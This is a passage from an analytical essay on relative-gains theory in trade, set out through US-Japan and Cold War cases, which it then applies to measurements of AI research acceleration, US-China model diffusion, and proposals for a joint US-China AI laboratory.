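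The satellite case concerned access to a market rather than a joint project. Japan reserved government satellite orders for its own manufacturers, which were behind the American ones and needed the experience. In 1989 the United States cited Japan's satellite purchasing under Super 301, a provision of American trade law that allowed retaliation against countries with unfair barriers. In 1990 Japan agreed to let foreign firms bid on its government satellites, except those built for research, and American firms then won most of the orders.

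In the case of high-definition television, the people worried about Japan lost the policy argument. Japan's public broadcaster had worked on the technology since the 1960s. American electronics firms asked for about $1.35 billion in government loans, guarantees and grants to catch up, and some officials in the Commerce Department, Congress and the Pentagon's research agency were sympathetic. Supporters argued that the gains would compound. A country that made the sets would buy the chips and displays, its chip and display makers would make better products at lower cost as volume grew, and computers and weapons would use those products next. Rhonda Crane compared the links between advanced television and other industries to a food chain, and wrote that the choice of a television system could secure the country's technology base or harm its economy and national security. Bush's economic advisers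 and budget office did not think the government should pick industries to support, and the administration refused the money.

Mastanduno concluded that America's relative decline had made officials more sensitive to Japan's gains, but that domestic institutions and economic beliefs determined which of their worries became policy. Free-traders and people worried about Japan could agree on forcing open a closed market, so the satellite policy met little resistance in Washington. Subsidies for television divided them. The FSX also divided the government, which settled on a compromise.

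Mastanduno's cases pass more of the test than Grieco's do. Senior officials said openly that Japan's gain was the problem, and in the FSX case they risked an agreement that both governments had already reached in order to reduce that gain. But the gain they feared was mostly commercial. Few of them expected a war with Japan, and the officials who wanted to sign were the military ones, whose job was to consider that possibility. Japan seems to have behaved in the same way. In the mid-1990s it was China's largest supplier of aid and its largest trading partner apart from Hong Kong, but it guarded its position much more closely against American and European firms. A state worried mainly about invasion would have been more careful with its large neighbour than with a distant ally.

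Those who saw Japan's commercial gains as a threat to American security could object that Liberman separates the two too sharply. Borrus and Zysman (1991), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, argued that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine the exercise of American power. *The U.S.-Japan Security Relationship After the Cold War* discusses both "spin-off", in which military technology finds civilian uses, and "spin-on", in which civilian technology strengthens the defence industry. If spin-on is strong, a lead in television screens is already part of a lead in cockpit displays, and a policy aimed at prosperity also serves security. But the more steps it takes to turn a commercial gain into a military one, the more can go wrong. Cynthia Beltz of the American Enterprise Institute argued in 1993 that planning which serves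 military purposes does not work for commercial ones. Success in a market depends on things no government can manage, such as consumers' taste for products that don't yet exist and the erratic pace of technical change.

### Do allies trade more?

If governments worry about how a partner will use its gains, they should trade more freely with allies than with adversaries. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested this in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993). Trade makes both partners richer and frees resources that either can spend on its forces. An ally's added strength helps protect one's own country, while an adversary's endangers it. Individual exporters have no reason to take these side effects, which economists call externalities, into account, so a government may do so with tariffs and other controls.

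Gowa and Mansfield expected the effect to be stronger in a bipolar world, where two great powers dominate, than in a multipolar one with several. An ally in a multipolar world may change sides and take its gains with it. During the Cold War, France and Japan had no realistic alternative to their alliance with the United States, so Washington could be fairly sure that their growth would keep strengthening its side.

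The study used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, and added a term for whether the two were allied. The data covered trade among the major powers over 80 years, beginning in 1905. Allies traded considerably more with each other than size and distance alone would predict, and the difference was larger in the bipolar period. These models usually use the logarithm of trade, so a coefficient of 0.4 on the alliance term, for example, would mean that allies trade about 49 per cent more than non-allies with economies of the same size and the same distance between them.

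Later work supports the security explanation in one respect. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* distinguishes alliances whose members promise to fight for one another from those that promise only neutrality, non-aggression or consultation. Between 1885 and 1990, major powers with defence pacts traded more with each other than non-allies did, but those with weaker agreements did not. This fits the externality argument, since a partner's strength helps a state only if the partner will use it on that state's behalf. If friendly relations between governments explained the extra trade, the weaker agreements should have raised trade too, at least somewhat.

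James Morrow and his co-authors tested alliances, shared democracy and similar political interests together in a study of major-power trade from 1907 to 1990. As described in PoliSciData's *Contrasting Theories*, they found that shared democracy and similar interests generally raised trade, but that alliances did not. If so, Gowa and Mansfield's alliance term may partly have picked up the effects of similar governments and interests.

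The finding on bipolarity also rests on a single period, the Cold War, which was the only time in these 80 years when two powers dominated. During the same period, the United States led a system of falling tariffs, and the Soviet Union ran a planned economy that traded little with capitalist countries for its own reasons. Statistics on trade volumes cannot separate the effect of bipolarity from these other causes.

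Decisions about particular goods are more informative, because the two countries stay the same while the military value of the good changes. From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc of weapons, nuclear goods and advanced industrial products such as computers. Yet the United States sold the Soviet Union large amounts of grain in the 1970s. President Carter restricted those sales in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and President Reagan lifted the restrictions the next year, though relations were no better. American farmers and computer makers both wanted the Soviet market, but Washington overruled the computer makers for decades. This is probably the best historical evidence that conversion into military power matters, and it comes from two rivals that both took the possibility of war seriously.

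### Trading with a future enemy

Liberman used two cases in which fear of relative gains should have been strong. Before 1914 Britain traded heavily with Germany, whose industry was overtaking its own and whose growing navy was designed with Britain in mind. Before 1941 the United States traded with Japan, which was conquering parts of China. If relative gains matter as much as neorealists think, Britain and the United States should have restricted this trade early. Britain never did so in peacetime. Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for tariffs from 1903, and in the 1906 election his party lost heavily to the defenders of free trade. The United States kept selling Japan scrap metal until 1940 and oil until 1941.

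Liberman took both cases as support for his view that relative gains matter little when there are several great powers. Britain had to consider France and Russia as well as Germany, and Germany could have bought many of the same goods elsewhere. Despite their dispute with Liberman, Gowa and Mansfield also found that politics affected trade less in multipolar periods. The two sides disagree mainly about the Cold War and whether its lessons apply to later periods.

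The objection to Grieco's cases also applies to his, in reverse. Britain may have kept trading because its officials were not worried, or because voters wanted cheap bread. In Mastanduno's television case, officials who worried about a rival's gains lost the argument at home, and someone who looked only at the outcome would have concluded that nobody was worried. A government's failure to restrict trade is therefore weak evidence about its fears unless its records also show that nobody with influence wanted restrictions for security reasons.

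The American restrictions on Japan were also not a response to unequal gains from trade. Washington tightened them as Japan moved further into China and Indochina, hoping to change Japanese policy. Japan depended on the United States for most of its oil, and when the supply stopped in the summer of 1941, its leaders had to choose between retreat and seizing oil in South-East Asia before their stocks ran out. Japan attacked the West, although theories of preventive war usually predict that the leading state will attack the one that is catching up. In Bonfatti's (2014) model of this kind of choice, a follower that depends on strategic imports may strike first if its rivals could blockade it. Cutting off trade to slow a rival's growth can thus bring on the war the policy was meant to prevent, which supports Liberman's warning that economic conflict can make a threat worse.

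The British case also bears on how far ahead governments look. In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), Brooks argued that realists disagree about this without noticing. In Waltz's neorealism, states react to the mere possibility of war, so they always put immediate military readiness ahead of long-term economic capacity. In what Brooks calls postclassical realism, states estimate how probable an attack is and may accept some military risk for a large enough economic gain. He cites Britain in the mid-1930s as a state that favoured its economy over maximum protection.

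This makes it difficult to use neorealism to explain fear of compounding gains. On Brooks's reading, neorealist states discount the future heavily. A loss of 100 in 20 years counts as about 36 today for a state with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, but only about 1 for a state with a factor of 0.8. A state that discounts so heavily should, like Levy's short-sighted leaders, tolerate a rival's slowly growing lead. The patient states in Brooks's second group have the most reason to refuse cooperation, and they will also give more weight to their own growing gains.

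### When gains accumulate

John Matthews argued in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) that how much present gains matter depends on their effect on later rounds. A state can tolerate a gap that ends with the deal, but it becomes more sensitive when the side that gains more today will also be better placed to win the next contract, negotiation or war. This would help explain why a government can be relaxed about one unequal bargain and alarmed by another with the same partner. Matthews's argument is the one that most directly concerns compounding, and economic work on increasing returns helps identify when present gains lead to later advantages.

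Aircraft makers have long known that each time they double the number of planes they have built, the next one costs about 20 per cent less. Suppose a firm in A has built 800 planes and a newcomer in B has built 100. The firm in A is three doublings ahead, so its next plane costs about half as much as the newcomer's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The size of this advantage explains why American officials worried about what Mitsubishi would learn from the FSX.

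But this kind of experience does not compound on its own. If each firm now builds another 800 planes, the totals are 1,600 and 900, and A's cost advantage shrinks from 49 per cent to about 17 per cent. The advantage grows only if A's share of new orders exceeds its share of all the planes built so far, which here means more than eight orders out of nine. That can happen when buyers flock to the cheapest producer, but it is much less likely when governments insist on buying some planes at home, as Japan did with satellites before 1990.

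The advantage also depends on how much of the experience stays with the firm that gained it. If half of what A's firm learned reaches the newcomer through licences, suppliers and engineers who change jobs, the newcomer has in effect built 500 planes instead of 100, and A's costs are only about 14 per cent lower. The FSX agreement was a channel for this kind of transfer, which is why the Commerce Department wanted to narrow it and Japan valued it.

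Research can produce a more lasting lead. *Hysteresis in the Trade Pattern* models two countries that differ only in their past experience of research. Researchers' productivity depends on their country's stock of knowledge, which grows with the research done there. If country A has twice country B's stock, the same number of researchers will make twice as many discoveries in A. A's firms can therefore outcompete B's in the high-technology market, and B's may give up research and make something else. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an advantage persists after its original cause has gone. The result depends on the assumption that knowledge stays inside the country. If B's researchers could use A's discoveries as easily as their own, a late start would not put them at a disadvantage.

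Even a lead of this kind may last only as long as the technology does. In Angus Maddison's estimates, Dutch income per head was about 50 per cent above Britain's in 1700 and about 12 per cent below it by 1820. A country that is very good at an old method has less reason to switch to a new one that is at first no better. Something like this happened in television. Japan's analogue system began regular broadcasts in 1991. A year earlier, the American firm General Instrument had proposed an all-digital system. The United States based its 1996 standard on that proposal, which made Japan's three decades of experience much less valuable.

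The people who had warned about Japan were partly right. Production of flat displays settled in East Asia and has stayed there, so the gains from making them appear to have accumulated. But the food-chain argument also predicted a general collapse of American electronics, or of American power, and neither happened, so an industry can have increasing returns without passing them on to the industries around it.

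Gowa and Mansfield returned to the subject in *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade* (2004). They found that alliances affect trade more strongly in goods produced with increasing returns than in goods produced with constant returns. They explain this by a commitment problem, although the result would also fit the view that governments are more careful about whom they trade with when gains accumulate. A firm often has to invest before it can sell goods with increasing returns in a foreign market. Suppose a firm in A would spend 60 on a factory to serve B and earn 100 from its sales there. Once the factory exists, B can impose a tariff that takes 50 of the 100. The firm will keep selling, since 50 is better than nothing, but it would not have spent 60 on the factory if it had foreseen the tariff. B would like to promise restraint, and the promise is more believable from an ally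 with other reasons to stay on good terms with A.

In this example, A's firm stays out because B might exploit it, regardless of how the two countries' gains compare. The 2004 result is therefore good evidence that increasing returns make trade depend more on political trust, but it doesn't show that governments refuse such trade because their partner would gain more.

The cases can be compared by whether early gains made later ones easier and whether the gains could be converted into military power.

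| Case | Did early gains make later ones easier? | Could they become military power? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs valuation, United States and Europe | Hardly | Hardly | Cooperation |
| Telephone and electrical equipment, United States and Europe | Somewhat, through larger production runs | Hardly | Long dispute, then a partial opening |
| FSX, United States and Japan | Yes, through know-how | Yes, but critics mostly feared civilian uses | A deal on tighter terms |
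| Satellites, United States and Japan | Yes, through experience | Somewhat | Washington forced open the market |
| High-definition television, United States and Japan | For displays, but not for Japan's analogue system | Somewhat, through chips and displays | Washington refused large subsidies |
| Grain, United States and Soviet Union | Hardly | Hardly | Trade, with one interruption |
| Computers, United States and Soviet Union | Yes, through better research and design | Yes | Western restrictions for four decades |

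Among allies in these seven cases, increasing returns led to harder bargaining but seldom to outright refusal. Seven cases cannot establish a rule, especially since scholars chose them partly because they were contentious. The FSX is the clearest example of harder bargaining. The American government withheld the know-how it least wanted to share and went ahead with the rest. It could do this because the flight-control code could be separated from the airframe and Japan still wanted the plane without the code.

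Computer sales to the Soviet Union are the only case in the table where the partner was a military rival and the gains both accumulated and converted easily. Western governments mostly refused to sell, but the Soviet Union had little technology to offer in return. A joint project in which both rivals contributed research and received the results would have posed a different choice. Governments usually don't propose such a project if they expect it to fail, so the deals most relevant to compounding are the least likely to leave a record of a refusal.

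## Measurements of whether AI gains compound, spread and become power

Few historical deals have covered goods that both accumulate and convert into military power, so anyone applying the formal models to AI has to estimate compounding, diffusion and conversion from current data. Several groups published measures of compounding and diffusion in 2025 and 2026, but there is much less evidence on conversion.

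### How much AI speeds up AI research

Gains in AI compound if better models help researchers build the next models sooner. One possible sign of this is a faster fall in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model trained to predict text does on text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's losses, even though publishing them shows competitors where the company stands. The losses fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

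Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier pace, but less than one year at the later pace.

AI may not have caused the change. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The loss figures are consistent with this explanation. They also leave out much of what makes models better, because they don't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. GPT-4o and o3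 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let outside evaluators see internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the assessment's central estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative,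 saying it could help other developers.

The public data also fit a rival explanation, that training models to reason sped up progress. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of notes begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 should not be the same improvement arriving later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found that three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Outsiders cannot settle which explanation is right while the key evidence is secret. But if reasoning training was responsible, progress should continue at its new pace, whereas if AI research is compounding, the pace should keep rising in 2027.

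OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the humans. But people still set the priorities, and planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

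Neither hours of agent work nor the amount of code translates directly into speed. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, but one of METR's *Notes* infers from this only that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. Researchers' own estimates vary widely. METR (2026) cites averages of about fourfold from an Anthropic document and twofold from its own study, and advises caution with both. METR (2026) also considered a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

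Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead works backwards from the doubling of overall progress. AI has not sped up the part of progress that comes from training on more chips, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and chips for experiments. If these matter equally, research output is proportional to √(labour × chips), so with the same chips, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra puts the present gain in labour at around tenfold, while Anthropic staff informally report twelvefold.

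If the twelvefold figure means doing the same work in less time, the tasks that AI cannot speed up must have taken no more than a twelfth of researchers' time before. If those tasks had taken a quarter, even an infinitely fast AI could not have made researchers more than four times as fast.

### Chips, energy and experiments

AI can speed up research without making progress accelerate indefinitely. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces better models. Weakness in any step can slow the whole loop.

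Progress accelerates only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. If each generation of models quadruples research labour while the number of chips stays fixed, research effort doubles with each generation under Cotra's square-root rule. If each generation also takes one and a half times as much effort to develop as the last, the wait between generations falls from 12 months to 9 and then to less than 7. If it takes three times as much, the wait grows from 12 months to 18 and then 27.

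Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to believe, but he remains unsure about the second. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training chips, which counts against the view that extra labour is useless without extra chips. Progress could still hit a ceiling at several times today's pace, and some algorithms may work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover them without more chips. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several.

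OpenAI's experience in August suggests how valuable chips are to researchers. New security rules cut the chips allocated to its Astra models by 59 per cent in a week, and researchers moved about 85 per cent of that capacity to other models. More chips also need more electricity, and companies cannot build power plants and grid connections as quickly as they can write software. Experiments also take time, and outside estimates that gw cites put the largest training runs at three to four months, however quickly researchers prepare them.

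METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running records of progress in public algorithm research, including chess software and the time needed to train a small language model. As of August 2026, progress had not clearly sped up in any of them, though METR acknowledged that the laboratories may be keeping their most useful discoveries secret.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

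Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale, is the best long-run measure of diffusion between the United States and China. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen.

An average can hide a change in the trend. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145, two points below xAI's Grok 4, released the same month. In December, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored just under 145, nine points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November. Each score has a margin of error of several points, but these pairs suggest that the gap widened in the second half of the year.

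Reports from 2026 seem to contradict one another:

- In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index.
- In July, ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June, down from 9 per cent in May.
- In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, put the gap at around 3 per cent.
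- In December, Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), described a ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28 per cent less.

Much of the difference comes from the tests. If two models score 97 and 94 on a nearly solved test, the gap is 3 per cent, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software and research tasks, and more private questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old version and twelfth under the new one. Qi thinks the new version measures what now matters, such as long independent work, and may have exposed a gap that older tests missed. That is plausible, but a single change of test cannot show how fast the gap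 is growing.

Lags in months are easier to compare with the growth example, though they also depend on definitions. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months or 8 points behind the best closed ones. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points takes nearly seven months. An analyst can count the lag from the frontier model just above the follower's score, from the one just below it, or between smooth trend lines, and the results can differ because companies release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers trend lines because either of the other methods can be off by the length of the gap between releases.

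All these comparisons use released models. If American laboratories keep stronger models for their own use, their real lead is longer by however many months they wait before releasing them.

### How gains spread, and what doesn't copy

Followers can use published methods without repeating the failed experiments behind them. They can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation that is now in dispute between Washington and Beijing. Open weights let a rival start from a finished model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all released models with open weights, so American firms can build on Chinese advances too.

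Catching up this way takes relatively little computation. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about one sixteenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model came out three months after GPT-5 and scored five points lower. Moonshot needed less computation partly because of its own ingenuity, and Qi gives Chinese firms considerable credit for efficient designs.

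American companies are now trying to slow the spread. The redactions in METR's assessment are one example. Anthropic also limited how much its Fable 5 model would help outsiders with frontier AI development, such as building pretraining systems or designing chips. That restriction targets the feedback loop, since a rival that could pay to use the best AI for research would share much of the leader's acceleration. The lag between open models and the best closed models has grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four months, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and links this to chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

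A model is a file, so copying it costs almost nothing. A rival that copies one still needs chips and electricity to run it, and these matter more as AI takes over research. Suppose A and B have equally good models and equally many researchers, but B has a fifth of A's chips. While people do the research, B's output is √(1/5), or 45 per cent, of A's under Cotra's rule. If agents running on those chips replace the people, B has a fifth of the labour as well as a fifth of the chips, so its output is 20 per cent of A's. If B stole A's best model, it would briefly draw level, but A would then improve its models five times as fast as B could on its own.

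### Turning a lead into power

The clearest public evidence that AI gains become power comes from computer security. The OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 39 flaws in 2026 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. METR confirmed that AI had found at least 18 of the 39. Mozilla disclosed 342 flaws in Firefox over the same part of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025.

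In the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws rose 45 per cent from the previous six months, while the number of flaws with known attacks rose 10 per cent. This gap may mean that defenders have benefited more so far, but it may also close, because attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

Defensive gains spread by themselves. A repair to OpenSSL protects Chinese and American systems alike once their operators install it. An attacker gains an advantage only from a flaw it keeps secret, and only until someone else finds and fixes it. If a rival's models reach the same level seven months later, many of those secrets may last no longer than that, though that could still be long enough to exploit them. Anthropic said that engineers without security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find serious flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning. In August,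 OpenAI restricted its own researchers' use of Astra after early signs that the model's hacking abilities might be at the level the company calls critical.

Weapons are different because armed forces must build, test and learn to use them. Suppose A gets a useful model seven months before B, but A's forces need three years to turn it into a working weapon and B's need two. B then has the weapon after 31 months and A after 36, even though A had the model first. If both needed three years, A would have the weapon seven months before B. The danger to B would depend on whether the weapon could defeat its forces before it caught up. No one has publicly measured how much a lead in language models improves a country's chance of winning a war, so the quantity that mattered most in Powell's model can only be guessed.

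Bargaining power is equally hard to measure, but the time B must wait for a substitute limits it. If B expects a free substitute for A's best model in four months, it should give up no more for access than four months' use is worth to it. A threat to withhold chips can last longer because replacing them requires a chip factory, which is harder to obtain than a downloadable model.

Some analysts think that comparing countries' best models measures the wrong thing. Qi describes a view common in the industry when the gap was narrow, that basic models would become interchangeable and competition would depend on applications and industry. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the United States rose before the First World War less by leading in new inventions than by training many engineers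 who could apply them across its economy. Germany led in chemicals but did not get the same benefit. On this view, a seven-month lead matters little when factories, hospitals and ministries take decades to reorganise. In the AI Index figures that Caixin summarises, the United States is ahead in private investment and China in robots.

Ding's argument fits economic growth and conventional military strength better than it fits hacking, where a small team with the best model can act without waiting for the rest of the country. It would also be weaker if AI agents could do much of the reorganising themselves. So how much a short lead matters depends on whether some decisive use of AI needs only a few people and many chips.

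### Comparing the measurements with the growth example

A steady lag of seven months would fit the cases in the growth and diffusion example where A's lead levels off. With the frontier rising 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. If Chinese laboratories would have gained only 7 points a year with nothing to copy, diffusion must have supplied the other 7, or about 86 per cent of the gap each year.

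The 7 points is an assumption, but it makes it possible to see what faster American progress or weaker diffusion would do.

| American progress, points a year | Chinese progress without diffusion | Share of the gap that diffusion closes each year | Gap at which the lead levels off | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 86% | 8 points | 7 months |
| 28 | 14 | 86% | 16 points | 7 months |
| 28 | 7 | 86% | 24.5 points | 10.5 months |
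| 14 | 7 | 43% | 16 points | 14 months |
| 28 | 7 | 43% | 49 points | 21 months |

If the rate of progress doubles in both countries, the lag stays at seven months but the gap in ability doubles. So if power depends on the size of the gap, a steady lag can hide a growing danger. If the rate doubles only in the United States and companies also halve diffusion, the lag triples and the gap grows sixfold.

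The lead levels off in every row because each country's own rate of progress is fixed. At a diffusion rate of 86 per cent, the lead would keep growing if each extra point of lead raised the American advantage by more than the 0.86 points a year that diffusion takes away. No one has measured this effect. Anthropic's doubled pace does not establish it, because a Chinese laboratory with equally good models seven months later might get the same acceleration if it had enough chips.

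The evidence through 2025 most resembles the cases in the growth example where diffusion is fast enough to stop the lead from growing. The evidence from late 2026 suggests stronger compounding and weaker diffusion, but it consists mainly of a revised test, a short run of loss figures and a heavily redacted assessment of one company. It does not show whether the lag will settle at ten months or keep lengthening. Even a precise forecast of the lag would not show whether the lead was dangerous, because nobody knows what gap in AI ability corresponds to the ratio of 1.5 at which A could coerce B.

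## Proposals for joint AI projects and shared research between rivals

If nobody knows how large a lead in AI would let one country coerce another, a cautious response is to ensure that neither has a lead. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China do this by building their most advanced AI together.

Goldstein and Salib first considered arms control and thought it would fail. A country that agrees to build fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals. But the AI models with military uses are the same ones that may cure diseases and speed up growth, so a country that gave up the military uses would also give up those benefits. Since models are easy to copy, the leader could also end the race at any time by giving its rival its best one. A promise to share would not be enough, since either side could build a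 better model in secret and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib concluded that the two countries need a joint laboratory, and that it has to be the best in the world so that each country can be confident it is not behind.

The laboratory would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. It would train one base model and tune one version to suit each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute (the computing power used to run finished models) roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib called this perhaps the most ambitious part of the plan. They thought it necessary because a country with one ten-thousandth of its rival's chips could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model.

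### The same model on unequal numbers of chips

Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about three quarters in May 2025 and China's at 15 per cent, so the United States had about five sixths of the two countries' combined total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives a later figure for China of about 11 per cent, measured by electricity use. A less unequal split, in which A has 75 of the pair's 100 chips and B has 25, is enough to show the difficulty.

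Without a joint project, A's best model does one unit of work per chip and B's does 0.6, so A gets 75 units of work from its 75 chips and B gets 15 from its 25. Suppose the joint laboratory's model would do two units per chip.

| Division of the chips (A/B) | A's work | B's work | A's gain | B's gain | A's work as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75/25, no joint project | 75 | 15 | none | none | 5 |
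| 75/25, joint model | 150 | 50 | 75 | 35 | 3 |
| 65/35, joint model | 130 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 1.9 |
| 50/50, joint model | 100 | 100 | 25 | 85 | 1 |

Under the equal split, B gains 60 more than A, which is the lead A had before. The difference is 60 however good the joint model is, because A and B can end up level only if A loses its whole lead. With Grieco's formula, A would refuse this split if its k, the weight it gives to the gap, were above 0.42. If the joint model were less than one and a half times as good as A's own, A would be worse off even with a k of zero.

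If each side keeps its own chips, A gains 40 more than B. This widens the gap in capability from 60 to 100, but A goes from having five times B's capability to three times. B is safer if coercion depends on the ratio, as it did in the growth example, but in more danger if it depends on how many AI agents A has left after matching all of B's.

A 65/35 split gives both sides the same gain, so neither would refuse it, however much it cared about gaps. The split is equivalent to A transferring 10 chips to B. But the right transfer depends on how good the joint model turns out to be, and nobody has built it yet. If the model did only 1.2 units of work per chip, the gains would be equal with no transfer, and if it did less, B would have to transfer chips to A.

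It is also generous to assume that the joint model would be twice as good as A's own. Under Cotra's square-root rule, in which research depends equally on labour and chips, a merged project with two equally large research staffs would progress 1.6 times as fast as A alone and 2.8 times as fast as B alone. If AI agents running on the chips did the research instead, the project would progress only 1.3 times as fast as A, but four times as fast as B. Automating research therefore gives the side with more chips less reason to merge. Suppose A's models would double in usefulness every year without the project. An equal split of chips would then leave A worse off for the first 11 months with human researchers and for the first 21 months with AI agents.

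Keeping the split equal would also require constant transfers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, cites an estimate that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025. Estimates for China range from under $40 billion, for the main cloud providers, to $98 billion. If the pair's chips grew at the world rate and each side bought them in proportion to its spending, A would again have 70 to 78 per cent of them within a year of an equal split. To prevent this, A would have to hand over 36 to 44 per cent of the chips it bought. Each side would also get only half the use of any chip it paid for, so both would probably buy fewer.

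### Power stations and factories

China may have an advantage in energy. Luong, writing for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that three Chinese regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, thought that China could build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could, if Chinese leaders came to see AI as a matter of survival. Even if the two countries divided chips equally, one could therefore get less use from them if it lacked the electricity to run its share.

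Luong describes two loops through which AI gains may compound. In the first, chips train better models. In the second, factories, warehouses and robots use the models and produce data that helps to improve later ones. China's manufacturing base gives it an advantage in the second loop, and its government has encouraged firms to treat data as a balance-sheet asset. A joint laboratory would share the model, but each country would keep the data from its own factories unless the agreement also covered that data.

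The two advantages might offset each other. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. If American leaders care most about having the most advanced models and Chinese leaders about using AI in factories, each side could think it had the better half of the bargain. But each could just as easily think it had the worse half, with Washington worrying about Chinese robots and Beijing about American chips. Luong's evidence shows that China is deploying AI widely but not how much the resulting data improves models, so it doesn't settle which loop is stronger.

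### Leaving, and cheating without leaving

A partner that leaves the laboratory takes the latest model with it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that no one knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. This partly protects the weaker side, because it would lose access to future models in a break-up but keep the ones it already has.

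After a break-up, as after a theft, the side with more chips would pull ahead again. In the 75/25 case, A would do research up to three times as fast as B. An equal split would prevent this only if B physically held its half. B has good reason to distrust an arrangement that gives it only remote use of machines on A's territory, because A could cut it off at any time. A has good reason to distrust shipping 25 chips to B, because B could leave the next day with half the chips and a copy of the best model. Small, regular shipments would reduce this commitment problem, because neither side would gain much by leaving after any one of them.

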